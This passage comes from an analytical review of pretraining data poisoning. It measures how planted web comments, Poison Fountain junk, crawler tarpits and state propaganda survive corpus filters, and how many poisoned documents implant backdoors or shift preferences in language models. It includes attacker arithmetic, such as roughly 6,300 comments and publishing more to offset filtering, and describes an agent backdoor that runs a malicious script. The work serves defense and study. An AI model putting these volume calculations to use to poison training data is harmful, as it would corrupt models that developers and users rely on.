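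In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to pages from Portugal's national web archive. Removing near copies within each of 71 collections cut 731 million documents to 148 million. The team then gave each surviving page a weight that rises with the size of its cluster, but capped the weight for very large clusters, which they regard as a sign of spam or boilerplate. Quality filtering and a second round of near-copy removal, this time across collections, reduced the corpus from 176 billion tokens to 41 billion.

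The weights are stored beside the text, and anyone who trains on the corpus can ignore them. Vinagre and colleagues also changed their software so that users can keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster and the cluster's size. A developer could use those labels to look for poison. A few hundred near copies of one product recommendation on otherwise unrelated sites would stand out, whereas ordinary deduplication would delete all but one of them and leave no sign of a campaign.

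## How much poison survives a complete pipeline, and whether that is enough

In a simulation of the Dolma 3 pipeline, about one in 25 comments planted on pages with comment sections survived. The filters let genuine comments through only slightly more often, and an attacker can make up for these losses by posting more. Whether the surviving comments would change a model depends on the attack. In one case, 250 documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor. Planted product recommendations clearly affected freshly pretrained models, but in the larger ones most of the effect faded after instruction tuning.

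### Planted comments in the Dolma 3 pipeline

Graf and colleagues made the most complete measurement, using a method they call HalfLife. They found pages with comments in a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and replaced those comments in the saved HTML with planted questions and answers. They then extracted the text with Resiliparse, as Dolma 3 does, and ran it through Dolma 3's filters. They also set up WordPress sites on their own machines to check that a posted comment would appear in a page's HTML. Three kinds of automated script posted comments there without an account, and an example comment came through text extraction intact.

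Each percentage in the table applies to the pages that passed the step before it.

| Step | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the heuristic filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

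The three filtering steps together let through 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of those with genuine comments. Pages with planted comments therefore survived about 0.76 times as often (5.5/7.2).

Graf and colleagues say the difference is not significant but report no statistical test. In a standard two-proportion test, a gap this large is significant once each group has about 1,600 pages. Their main sample should have supplied about 4,400 pages, if they ran the filters on every page whose comments survived extraction. Pages from the same site tend to pass or fail together, which makes the effective sample smaller, but the gap may well be real.

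Even if the gap is real, it would not show that the filters detected the poison. The planted texts averaged 37.5 words, so if they replaced longer comments, they would have pushed some short pages below the minimum length. Either way, the gap makes little practical difference. At a relative survival of 0.76, an attacker has to post about 1.3 times as many comments as someone posting ordinary ones to get the same number through. Repeated rewording by a language model did not significantly raise survival.

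Comparing the planted comments with web pages in general would have made the filters look better at detecting poison. In the Olmo 3 figures, heuristic and language rules kept 15.3% of all documents, and the quality step later kept 60% of each topic. Multiplied together, these give 9.2%, against which the planted comments' relative survival would be only 0.6. But pages with genuine comments also fall short of 9.2%, so part of that gap has nothing to do with poison. (The two sets of pages also come from different years.)

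### How many comments an attacker would have to post

Multiplying the steps gives the inclusion probability for a page chosen at random from the crawl:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would therefore have to try about 186,000 random pages. That number sounds more discouraging than it should, because almost 97% of those pages have no comments and the attacker can skip them. If we count only pages with comments, the calculation becomes

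250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

Even this includes some avoidable losses. About 60% of the pages that passed the heuristic filters then failed the English filters, presumably mostly because they were in another language. An attacker who posted only on English pages would avoid most of this loss. If those pages passed the other steps at the same rate as the rest, about 2,600 posts would be enough.

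Attackers have many places to post. The snapshots behind Olmo 3 averaged about 2.4 billion documents each, and 3.4% of that is about 80 million pages with comments.

Graf and colleagues note that the 0.13% exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, but the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, whereas Wikipedia's is a share of the documents left afterwards. If pages with comments survive about as often as other pages, an attacker who commented on all of them would reach nearly 2% of the filtered documents. No realistic campaign would approach this upper bound, because it would require posting on some 80 million pages.

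### Doubts about the 0.13%

The paper's figures for the inclusion probability are inconsistent. Its introduction gives 0.15%, which would lower the number of random pages from 186,000 to about 167,000, but this difference is too small to matter.

A larger uncertainty is whether the 3.4% includes comment forms that require an account. An appendix lists 372,883 pages with comment platforms, and only 84,429 of them (23%) let people comment without one. If the 3.4% does include forms that require an account, the inclusion probability for an attacker without accounts falls to about 0.03%, and the attacker would need about 820,000 random pages for 250 poisoned documents to survive.

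The main estimate may already count only pages with open comment forms, in which case it needs no correction. The main text describes 181,857 pages sampled from 200 of the snapshot's archive files, yet the appendix finds twice that many pages with comments in only 100 files. Perhaps the appendix covers every page in its files and the main text covers a small sample. If a file holds about 25,000 pages, a normal size for Common Crawl, then 15% of the pages in the appendix's files have comments and 3.4% have open forms. Whether or not the main estimate needs correction, an attacker who can tell which forms are open still needs about 6,300 successful posts, provided that pages with open forms pass the filters as often as the others.

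Real attacks would also be harder than the simulation, partly because live sites have spam protection. Another reason is that the calculation starts from pages Common Crawl has already captured, whereas a real attacker has to post a comment and hope the crawler returns before a moderator deletes it. Some pages will never be captured again, although a comment that stays online for years gets several chances.

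The method can also rule out a route. Graf and colleagues looked for automatically placed advertisements on 330,567 pages from the same snapshot and found more than a million advertising slots. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisements load only when the page's code runs, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. None of the slots contained a text advertisement.

The researchers then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs the code. Most slots filled, but three quarters of them loaded the advertisement in a separate frame whose text cannot be read from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but that text was only topic links that Google generates for unfilled slots or stray program code. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers place in the page themselves.

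### Faulty text in three other pipelines

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues reproduced three pipelines other than Dolma 3's (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-Baseline) and tested them on text from Poison Fountain, the project that feeds faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. In August 2026 they collected 2,000 of its responses, of which 968 were text and 1,003 were computer code. Three people checked a sample of 158 text documents and found that 69.6% contained an invented fact, broken logic or a similar defect.

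The next table shows how much of this text and of several kinds of genuine text survived. The English row covers only crawled pages that had passed language identification.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Crawled pages in all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Crawled pages in English | 33.2% | 46.8% | not given |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

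Poison Fountain text survives FineWeb's filters at 0.39 times the rate of crawled English pages. The ratio is 1.5 against all crawled pages, which would mean that the filters favour poison, but most of those pages are not in English.

Even that comparison is misleading, because most Poison Fountain text imitates technical documentation, which FineWeb's filters remove almost entirely. Documentation is full of numbers and symbols, and a single Gopher rule, which requires at least 80% of words to contain a letter, accounts for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain text removed. FineWeb kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain documents written in that style, about five times its rate for genuine documentation. C4's filters kept about half of each. The DCLM-Baseline figures are based on about one surviving Poison Fountain document and four surviving crawled pages, too few to compare.

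FineWeb's filters also did not appear to remove defective documents from Poison Fountain's output at a higher rate than sound ones. They kept 27 of the 158 documents that people had checked, and 23 of those were defective. That is a higher share than in the whole sample, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

Quality classifiers did no better. DCLM-Baseline's classifier alone would have kept 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text, compared with 11.2% of the English pages from the crawl. This supports the suspicion that a poisoned page can outscore clean ones when it resembles the developers' examples of good text. In the full pipeline, earlier steps had already removed nearly all of the Poison Fountain text.

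Zhang and colleagues reproduced the filters used for StarCoder2, a programming model. The filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files, a relative survival of 0.99. About two thirds of the code was defective both before and after filtering.

They also ran three older attacks through the pipelines, including the jailbreaking attack whose poisoned and clean versions survived at similar rates. Another attack hides a rare word in film reviews, and its poisoned and clean versions survived equally often in all three text pipelines. The third plants flaws in a code-completion model, and the survival rate of its poisoned files was at most 3.3 percentage points lower than that of the clean ones. A perplexity filter removed slightly more of the poisoned reviews, but none of the published pipelines includes one.

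### Why 250 documents were enough for one backdoor

An attacker also needs to know how much surviving poison is enough. The best evidence is from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of data, to separate the effect of model size from that of training data.

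They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination three times. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. To test the backdoor, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

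With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size and had raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It did not work at any size with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was about 20 times smaller. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that this offsets the extra clean text.

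The charts Anthropic published with the result help explain the failures. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models showed almost no effect until they had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then the effect rose steeply. A run with only 100 therefore ended around the point where the backdoor would have started to appear. The smallest models needed about 150 to 250.

A second experiment suggests that the number of poisoned examples also matters for attacks that do something other than produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that included text switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, although the attack needed more of them when many appeared in the same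 training batch.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The researchers then taught the model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and this removed the backdoor almost completely. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a similar backdoor did survive such training when 0.001% of 100 billion tokens were poisoned. That is about a million tokens, compared with the 420,000 in 250 of these documents.

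### Making up for removal with volume

Suppose that filters remove 60% of an attacker's documents. If the attacker publishes 250, only 100 remain, and in these experiments 100 failed. The filter has therefore stopped the attack. But if the attacker publishes 625, then 250 remain and the attack works again. If filters remove a share r of the poison, the number to publish is

250 / (1 − r)

| Share removed | Left if the attacker publishes 250 | Needed for 250 to remain |
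|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 625 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | usually none | 250,000 |

The attacker doesn't need to know r precisely, because the only drawback of publishing too many documents is that the attack becomes more visible. The developer is in a worse position, because a filter that removes 90% of the poison only forces the attacker to publish ten times as many documents. The developer also doesn't know exactly how much poison is safe, since Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents.

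The 250 documents that planted a backdoor were whole pages that consisted largely of gibberish, and nobody ran them through filters. HalfLife measured the survival of short, readable questions and answers on other people's pages. Combining the two results therefore doesn't show that 6,300 comments would plant a backdoor, though Graf and colleagues come close to concluding this when they use 250 as the target for their comments.

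Souly and colleagues' documents were also much longer, averaging 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50. (The random strings were built from 400 to 900 tokens each, but the models' own tokenizer probably split them into smaller pieces.) If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, about 8,400 comments would have to survive to supply as many tokens as those documents did. At HalfLife's survival rate, an attacker would need to post on more than 210,000 pages with comments.

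Posting the full-length gibberish as comments would not solve the problem. A 1,680-token comment under an 840-token article makes up two thirds of the page, too much for the article to hide from the filters. Human moderators would also notice it. Shorter gibberish comments might pass, but no published experiment has tested how many would be needed to poison a model.

Publishing more would not help against a rule that catches a feature common to all the gibberish pages.

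### What planted recommendations did to models

In a separate test, Graf and colleagues trained models on their own kind of poison, text that recommended Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they used 40 handwritten questions with answers that favoured the first company. They mixed these into text from Dolma 3 at three rates and trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then instruction-tuned each model on clean example conversations.

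To measure the effect, they used 20 new questions for each pair and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice or to the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference. The table covers poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. It gives the change in score, in percentage points, from a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs.

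| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.01% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.01% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
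| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the largest model trained with 0.1% poison preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After tuning, the difference shrank from 19.0 points to 2.6. At this poison rate, about 40% of the effect survived tuning in the smallest model, and less than 15% survived in the two largest.

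The remaining 2.6-point shift may well be noise. The test had only 60 questions, so a shift of that size amounts to one or two changed answers. The shift also barely grew with the dose, as a hundred times as much poison moved the largest model's result only from +2.3 to +2.6. However, almost all the tuned models shifted in the attacker's direction, which would be unlikely if the poison had no lasting effect.

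The poison's format made almost no difference before tuning. At the largest size, plain question-and-answer poison gave +19.3 points and unlabelled text gave +18.2. After tuning, these fell to +2.2 and −0.3 respectively.

### Whether the count or the share matters for preferences

Graf and colleagues describe their doses as shares of the training text, but their results also allow a rough test of whether the number of poisoned comments matters more than the share. Larger models trained on more text, so the same share contained more comments. At about 50 tokens per comment, a small model with a high share sometimes trained on about as many poisoned comments as a large model with a low share.

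| Comments seen, roughly | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, a tenth of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 6,000 | 65 million, 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million, 0.001%: +11.1 |
| 10,000 to 12,000 | 150 million, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| 52,000 to 57,000 | 65 million, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| 104,000 to 120,000 | 150 million, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01%: +18.7 |

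In three of the four rows, the two models shifted by nearly the same amount despite a tenfold difference in share. The last two rows are weak evidence because the effect levels off near 20 points whatever the dose. Of the first two, one fits the idea that the count matters and the other fits it less well. Larger models may also learn preferences more easily. The data are therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

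The answer makes a large difference to an attacker. If the count matters, about 10,000 surviving comments might shift a large model by some 11 points before tuning. At HalfLife's survival rate, an attacker would have to post on roughly 260,000 pages with comments for that many to survive.

If what matters is the poisoned share of the corpus, an attacker needs more poison as the corpus grows. The 3.15 billion distinct web documents in Olmo 3's final mix average 840 tokens each, or about 2.6 trillion tokens in total. To make up even 0.001% of that, an attacker would need about 530,000 surviving comments, which would mean posting on more than 13 million pages.

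The highest dose in the experiment is larger than any plausible campaign could achieve. An attacker who left one comment on every crawled page that has comments would reach nearly 2% of the filtered documents, but each comment would be only about 6% of its page, so the poison would make up about 0.1% of the tokens. That is roughly the dose that shifted the largest model by 19 points, though a hundredth of it still shifted the same model by 11.2 points.

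The training set-up also differed from a real campaign in ways that could help or hurt an attacker. Each run repeated the same 40 texts, whereas a real campaign could use many more wordings. At the lowest dose, the largest model was trained on each text about 260 times. The researchers chose the dose directly, so these runs did not test the filters. All the models were far smaller than current commercial ones.

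### Attacks that partial filtering weakens

The 250-document result may not extend to more complicated behaviour. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's script. They tried smaller doses of the version triggered by a rare string of punctuation. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, or about half a million documents, a 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. The figure fell to 0.8% with about 50,000 documents and was 1.4% with 2,500. The researchers attribute the slight rise to noise, since they trained only one model at each dose.

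These results suggest that imperfect filters can help more than Hu and colleagues allow. A filter that removed nine tenths of the poisoned documents would have reduced the attack's success from about 20% of prompts to about 1%. Even 1% could be serious, because a single success lets the attacker run any program on the user's machine. But to restore the original dose, the attacker would have to place about five million poisoned documents in the crawl. The more effective version of the attack, which reacts to ordinary file paths, might need fewer, but Hu and colleagues did not test it at lower doses.

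Their results also differ from those of Graf and colleagues on the effect of model size. In larger models, planted recommendations faded more during tuning, but the agent backdoor was stronger. After all training stages, the version triggered by file paths succeeded on 13.1% of prompts at 600 million parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Post-training brought out this backdoor because the model first had to learn how to answer as an agent. Developers therefore cannot safely assume that post-training will remove the poison that filters miss.

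Some poison has no particular behaviour to plant and simply makes a model worse. For this kind, the poisoned share of the corpus matters directly. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models similar to OLMo on text with varying amounts of random poison. They measured how much higher each model's perplexity on clean text was than that of a matching clean model, and found that the increase roughly followed a power law:

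damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

Here C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Because the formula depends on the share, a filter that removes poisoned and clean pages equally does nothing to limit the damage. When poison is rare, filtering multiplies its share by the relative survival, and so multiplies the damage by

(relative survival)^a

With a relative survival of 0.5, the damage would halve if a were 1 and fall to a quarter if a were 2.

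Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a should normally be 2 if poison changes the training objective smoothly and the clean model is exactly at its optimum. The error curve is almost flat near that optimum, so a little poison, which moves the model only slightly, adds very little error. In their trained models, however, the fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training.

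They explain this with a simplified regression problem in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples also limits the influence of poison, but it discards some of that information. The best compromise depends on the amount of poison, which produces fractional exponents. If q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, the exponent a is q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows in step with the data, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. For q = 4, a is 0.67 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so halving the share of poison would reduce the damage to 63% or 35% of its original level, respectively.

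These formulas describe the simplified problem, and applying them to language models requires further assumptions. The experiments also used larger shares of poison than most studies of backdoors. Still, the results suggest that filters could limit the damage from large quantities of bad text even if they missed much of it, as long as they removed a larger fraction of it than of clean text. FineWeb's filters would do this to Poison Fountain's output, reducing its share relative to other English pages to about 39% of the original level, but C4's would raise that share slightly.

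## What happened to propaganda and deliberate junk already on the web

Governments and activists have already put hostile text online, and we can check the simulations against what happened to it. Much state propaganda has passed the filters used to build open corpora, and some has evidently passed commercial developers' filters. Filters have generally removed computer-generated nonsense more often, unless the page was laid out like an ordinary article. Few of these cases include a comparison with similar clean text, so we can seldom tell whether filters treated the hostile text differently.

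### Propaganda in Common Crawl and in one of Meta's models

The most detailed cases come from *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for Russian and Chinese propaganda, then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training, could reproduce any of it. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest.

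| Source | Pages in Common Crawl | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network's English-language site | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No meaningful test possible |
| One RT article about "biolabs" | At least 17 captures in 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
| RRN, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 in 2023 | Nothing |
| Articles on China's Glassbridge sites | Empty pages | Nothing |
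| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable pages | One release almost word for word, and some firms' contact details |

In January 2023, the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article repeating a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. A Meta model produced a long word-for-word continuation of the article, which is hard to explain unless Meta trained on it or a copy of it, so this piece of propaganda almost certainly got past Meta's filters. DFRLab thinks the model memorized the article because Common Crawl had archived it 17 times. But Meta deduplicates its web text, so 17 captures of one page should not normally become 17 training copies. Other sites may have reprinted the article with small changes, and such copies often survive deduplication. One article on a popular and persistent claim isn't enough to estimate how often propaganda gets through.

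DFRLab correctly concluded that pages in Common Crawl don't always end up in a model's training data, but the RRN test can't show that Meta's filters removed the site's articles, because models mostly recall text that they have seen repeatedly. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments with hidden passages, a single copy left only a faint trace. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) lists an existing dataset of 14,000 articles from RRN and a second propaganda site. If the archived RRN pages covered even half that many articles, each article would have been captured fewer than 1.5 times on average, so Llama could have trained on all of them and still failed the test.

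A fairer test would include ordinary news articles with equally few captures. If the model could complete those but not RRN's, filtering would be the more likely explanation.

Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through sites posing as independent news. Their pages load the article text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archived pages were missing the articles before any filtering began. Automatically placed advertisements are missing from Graf and colleagues' corpus for the same reason.

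Press releases on the same sites didn't depend on JavaScript. One advertised an Iraq War documentary from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, and Llama reproduced the release almost word for word. But the release also went out through PR Newswire, a service that sends announcements to many outlets, so Llama may not have learned it from a Glassbridge site.

Pravda is a network of pro-Kremlin websites that publish propaganda in bulk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, cites investigations that counted 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concluded that the network's main aim was apparently to flood training data. Pravda's English-language site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect, but Common Crawl has archived them much more slowly than the site has added them. If all 40,000 archived pages were in a single snapshot of 2 billion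 pages, they would make up 0.002% of it.

DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models' answers about Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text. Its audit could not test this because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

### Pravda-linked pages in a filtered corpus

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi looked for Pravda pages before and after quality filtering. He searched 29.1 billion documents in Common Crawl data from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains associated with the network, which he took from published lists. He found 3,783 documents from 2013, 879,992 from 2020 and 1,966,501 from 2024. About 34% were in Ukrainian and another 34% in Slovak. He left out English because he lacked the computing power.

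These counts probably include a lot of honest journalism. Brandizzi's matches go back to 2013, but DFRLab dates the growth of the English-language Pravda site to 2023, and a French government agency exposed the wider network in February 2024. Ukraine and Slovakia each have an established newspaper with Pravda in its name, which could explain why Ukrainian and Slovak dominate the counts.

Brandizzi warns that some of the sites carry ordinary news, and he classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda. He used a model that converts text into numbers representing its meaning to compare each document with phrases such as "liberation of Donbas". This measures a document's subject better than its stance, so an article criticising the phrase might also match.

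He then searched Nemotron, an NVIDIA dataset that divides web text by quality.

| Part of Nemotron | Documents from the listed domains | Rate per million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 6,920 | 2 |
| High quality | 21,998 | 30 |

The rates imply that the high-quality part contains about 730 million documents and the other part about 3.5 billion. The high-quality part therefore has about 17% of the documents but 76% of the matches. Brandizzi took this as a sign that sophisticated filters may be poor at catching subtle propaganda.

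The figures show that NVIDIA's quality scoring failed to push these sites into the low-quality part. But the comparison is with all web pages, many of which are adverts or product lists, and professional news of any kind probably scores well against those. If most of the matches came from real newspapers, the scoring worked as intended. It would be better to compare confirmed Pravda network articles with independent news in the same language. If the 2.68% estimate also holds for the high-quality part, about 590 of its documents are hardcore propaganda.

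### State media in finished corpora

Li and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by starting with a list of known outlets. They matched 1,183 web addresses of state media against FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2, and collected 118 million articles from 136 countries. All had passed the corpora's filters and deduplication. Removing repeats across snapshots would leave about half, or 58 million.

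"State media" here includes both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose governments control what they publish. Russian outlets, all of which Li and colleagues class as controlled, supplied 8.26 million of the English pages. State media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each snapshot. The share is much larger in some languages with little web text. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages came from controlled outlets.

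These figures can't give a survival rate because they don't include a count of the same outlets' pages before filtering. They do show that FineWeb's filters let through millions of pages from controlled outlets. This is unsurprising, since a state news agency employs professional writers and its articles look like other news.

Crawling itself may have raised the share of propaganda before any filter ran. Among English state-media pages, the proportion from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The steepest rise began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to independent publishers blocking crawlers. (They applied 2025 labels to every year. With labels from 2022, the rise is from 33% to 82%.)

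State-written text also spreads far beyond official websites. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for it in CulturaX, a multilingual corpus of cleaned and deduplicated text from Common Crawl. They looked for documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX that shared long runs of words with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes approved news.

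More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. A small share of a corpus can therefore be a large share of the training data on one subject. This supports DFRLab's worry about Pravda more than the raw page count does.

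Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. A blocklist of those domains would have left about 2.7 million matching documents in the corpus. Some of these may quote state media to criticise it, since the method detects copied wording whether or not the document endorses it.

Waight and colleagues also found signs of this text in commercial models, whose filters outsiders can't inspect. They picked 20-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it supplied the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from CulturaX. This is good evidence that the developers' filters did not remove all the state-scripted text. The filters may still have removed a larger share of it than of the CulturaX text, because governments have their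 scripts reprinted so often that a model could memorize the phrases even if many copies were removed.

At least one developer now deliberately filters out propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* describes steps to filter Russian state propaganda, including a check on the topics of Russian-language text. Its developers knew of no earlier model whose makers had done this.

### What further training on state media did

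Waight and colleagues tested whether state-scripted text changes a model's answers by further pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen relatively little Chinese, on three sets of Chinese documents. The first contained news that the government had scripted. The second contained unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date. The third was a random sample of CulturaX without either kind of news. They then gave each model standard post-training in English.

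They then asked questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared the answers with those of a model that had received only the post-training. A result of 50% would mean no difference. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less.

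One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on CulturaX answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news rejected the label and used the term "people's democracy". The effect also spread to other languages. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, the project's interactive page on this experiment, reports that the effect was largest in languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

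Comparing the scripted articles with matched news separates the effect of the scripts from that of reading Chinese news about the same events. But the dose was unrealistic. The model was trained on the scripted articles alone at the end of its pretraining, whereas in a normal corpus they would be scattered among billions of documents. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such text pushes answers in the government's favour, but it doesn't show how far it would push a model trained in the usual way. The researchers also chose the articles themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether filters would remove them.

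Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional, since the Chinese government wrote this text for human readers. They worry that governments will now start writing for models.

### Poison Fountain and the reply to it

Poison Fountain's makers "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems," according to a statement that Futurism quoted in January 2026. Website owners who join can set up their servers to recognise AI companies' crawlers and forward their requests to the project's server, which generates new faulty code or text for each request.

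The errors can be hard to spot. A code sample posted in atomic128's Hacker News thread *Poison Fountain* calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite. It gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about 1,000 too many, and subtracts the satellite's altitude instead of adding it. The rest looks like normal, well-commented code.

FaceDeer (2026), a forum user, gave the usual reply that "filtering out poison will happen as a side effect" of ordinary curation, and compared the project to someone urinating in a river upstream of a water treatment plant. Participants in atomic128's discussion suggested methods such as searching for known strings, measuring how statistically unusual the text is, and using a small language model to check whether it makes sense.

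In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues report measurements relevant to each of these suggestions, and none supports the reply. Searching for known strings fails because each error that human annotators confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 responses from the service. The strings that did recur were genuine material, such as software licences.

The text was more predictable than real web pages, with a median perplexity of 31 compared with 42 for FineWeb, so a filter that keeps predictable text would be more likely to keep it. The code did not stand out either. Almost all of it was syntactically valid, and 3.0% of it referred to software packages that the researchers could not find, compared with 10.0% of real code.

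Using a language model, as suggested, worked somewhat better. The team gave six models the human annotators' instructions and asked them to identify defective documents. The best model agreed with the human labels 80% of the time. But this tested whether models could find errors within Poison Fountain's output, and the team did not report how many genuine documents the models would have flagged, which a developer would need to know before deleting anything. Newer models may well be better at identifying defective documents.

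Developers' filters may matter less if hardly any deliberate junk reaches them. Zhang and colleagues found only 14 captures of Poison Fountain's output (ten of code and four of text) in Common Crawl from January to June 2026, all from the project's own server. They also found one independent website that used the service, but Common Crawl had no record of it. The true number could be higher, because the output changes with every request and nobody can search the archive for it, so the researchers could check only addresses that people had disclosed.

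The StarCoder2 filters kept 93.6% of the code, but they select files from public code repositories, so that figure applies only if someone uploads the code to one. A tool called Slopinator already automates these uploads. Code that stays on a web page would have to pass filters for prose, such as C4's rule against curly brackets.

No published measurement appears to settle the question for commercial developers. Zhang and colleagues tested only copies of public pipelines, without access to any company's private filters, and did not train a model on the filtered data to see whether it does harm.

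### Nonsense that traps crawlers

Zhang and colleagues also traced one page from its website into a released training corpus. The page was made by Nepenthes, an anti-AI tool known as a crawler tarpit, which leads crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time. Nepenthes writes its pages with a Markov chain, which picks each word according to which words followed the previous ones in real text. The result looks like English but makes no sense. For example, one sentence has the Red Sox playing against the Dutch, somewhere outside the population of Las Vegas.

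Common Crawl captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze in two snapshots from 2025. Zhang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from those snapshots and found one of the 36, with a timestamp that matched the capture to the second. One page is weak evidence on its own, but the team's copy of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, and at that rate about one of the 36 would survive. The same copy kept 33.2% of English pages from the crawl. Nepenthes pages were therefore about 9% as likely to survive as English pages, so FineWeb's filters select strongly against this kind of junk.

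The filters don't remove tarpit pages for being nonsense. A blogger's tarpit used a Markov chain to generate its text, yet 69.1% of its distinct archived pages survived the FineWeb pipeline, about twice the rate for ordinary English pages. Researchers rebuilt the tarpit's page layout, filled it with their own nonsense, and changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the page | Survived FineWeb | Survived C4 |
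|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt layout | 91.9% | 49.2% |
| No punctuation at the ends of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% |
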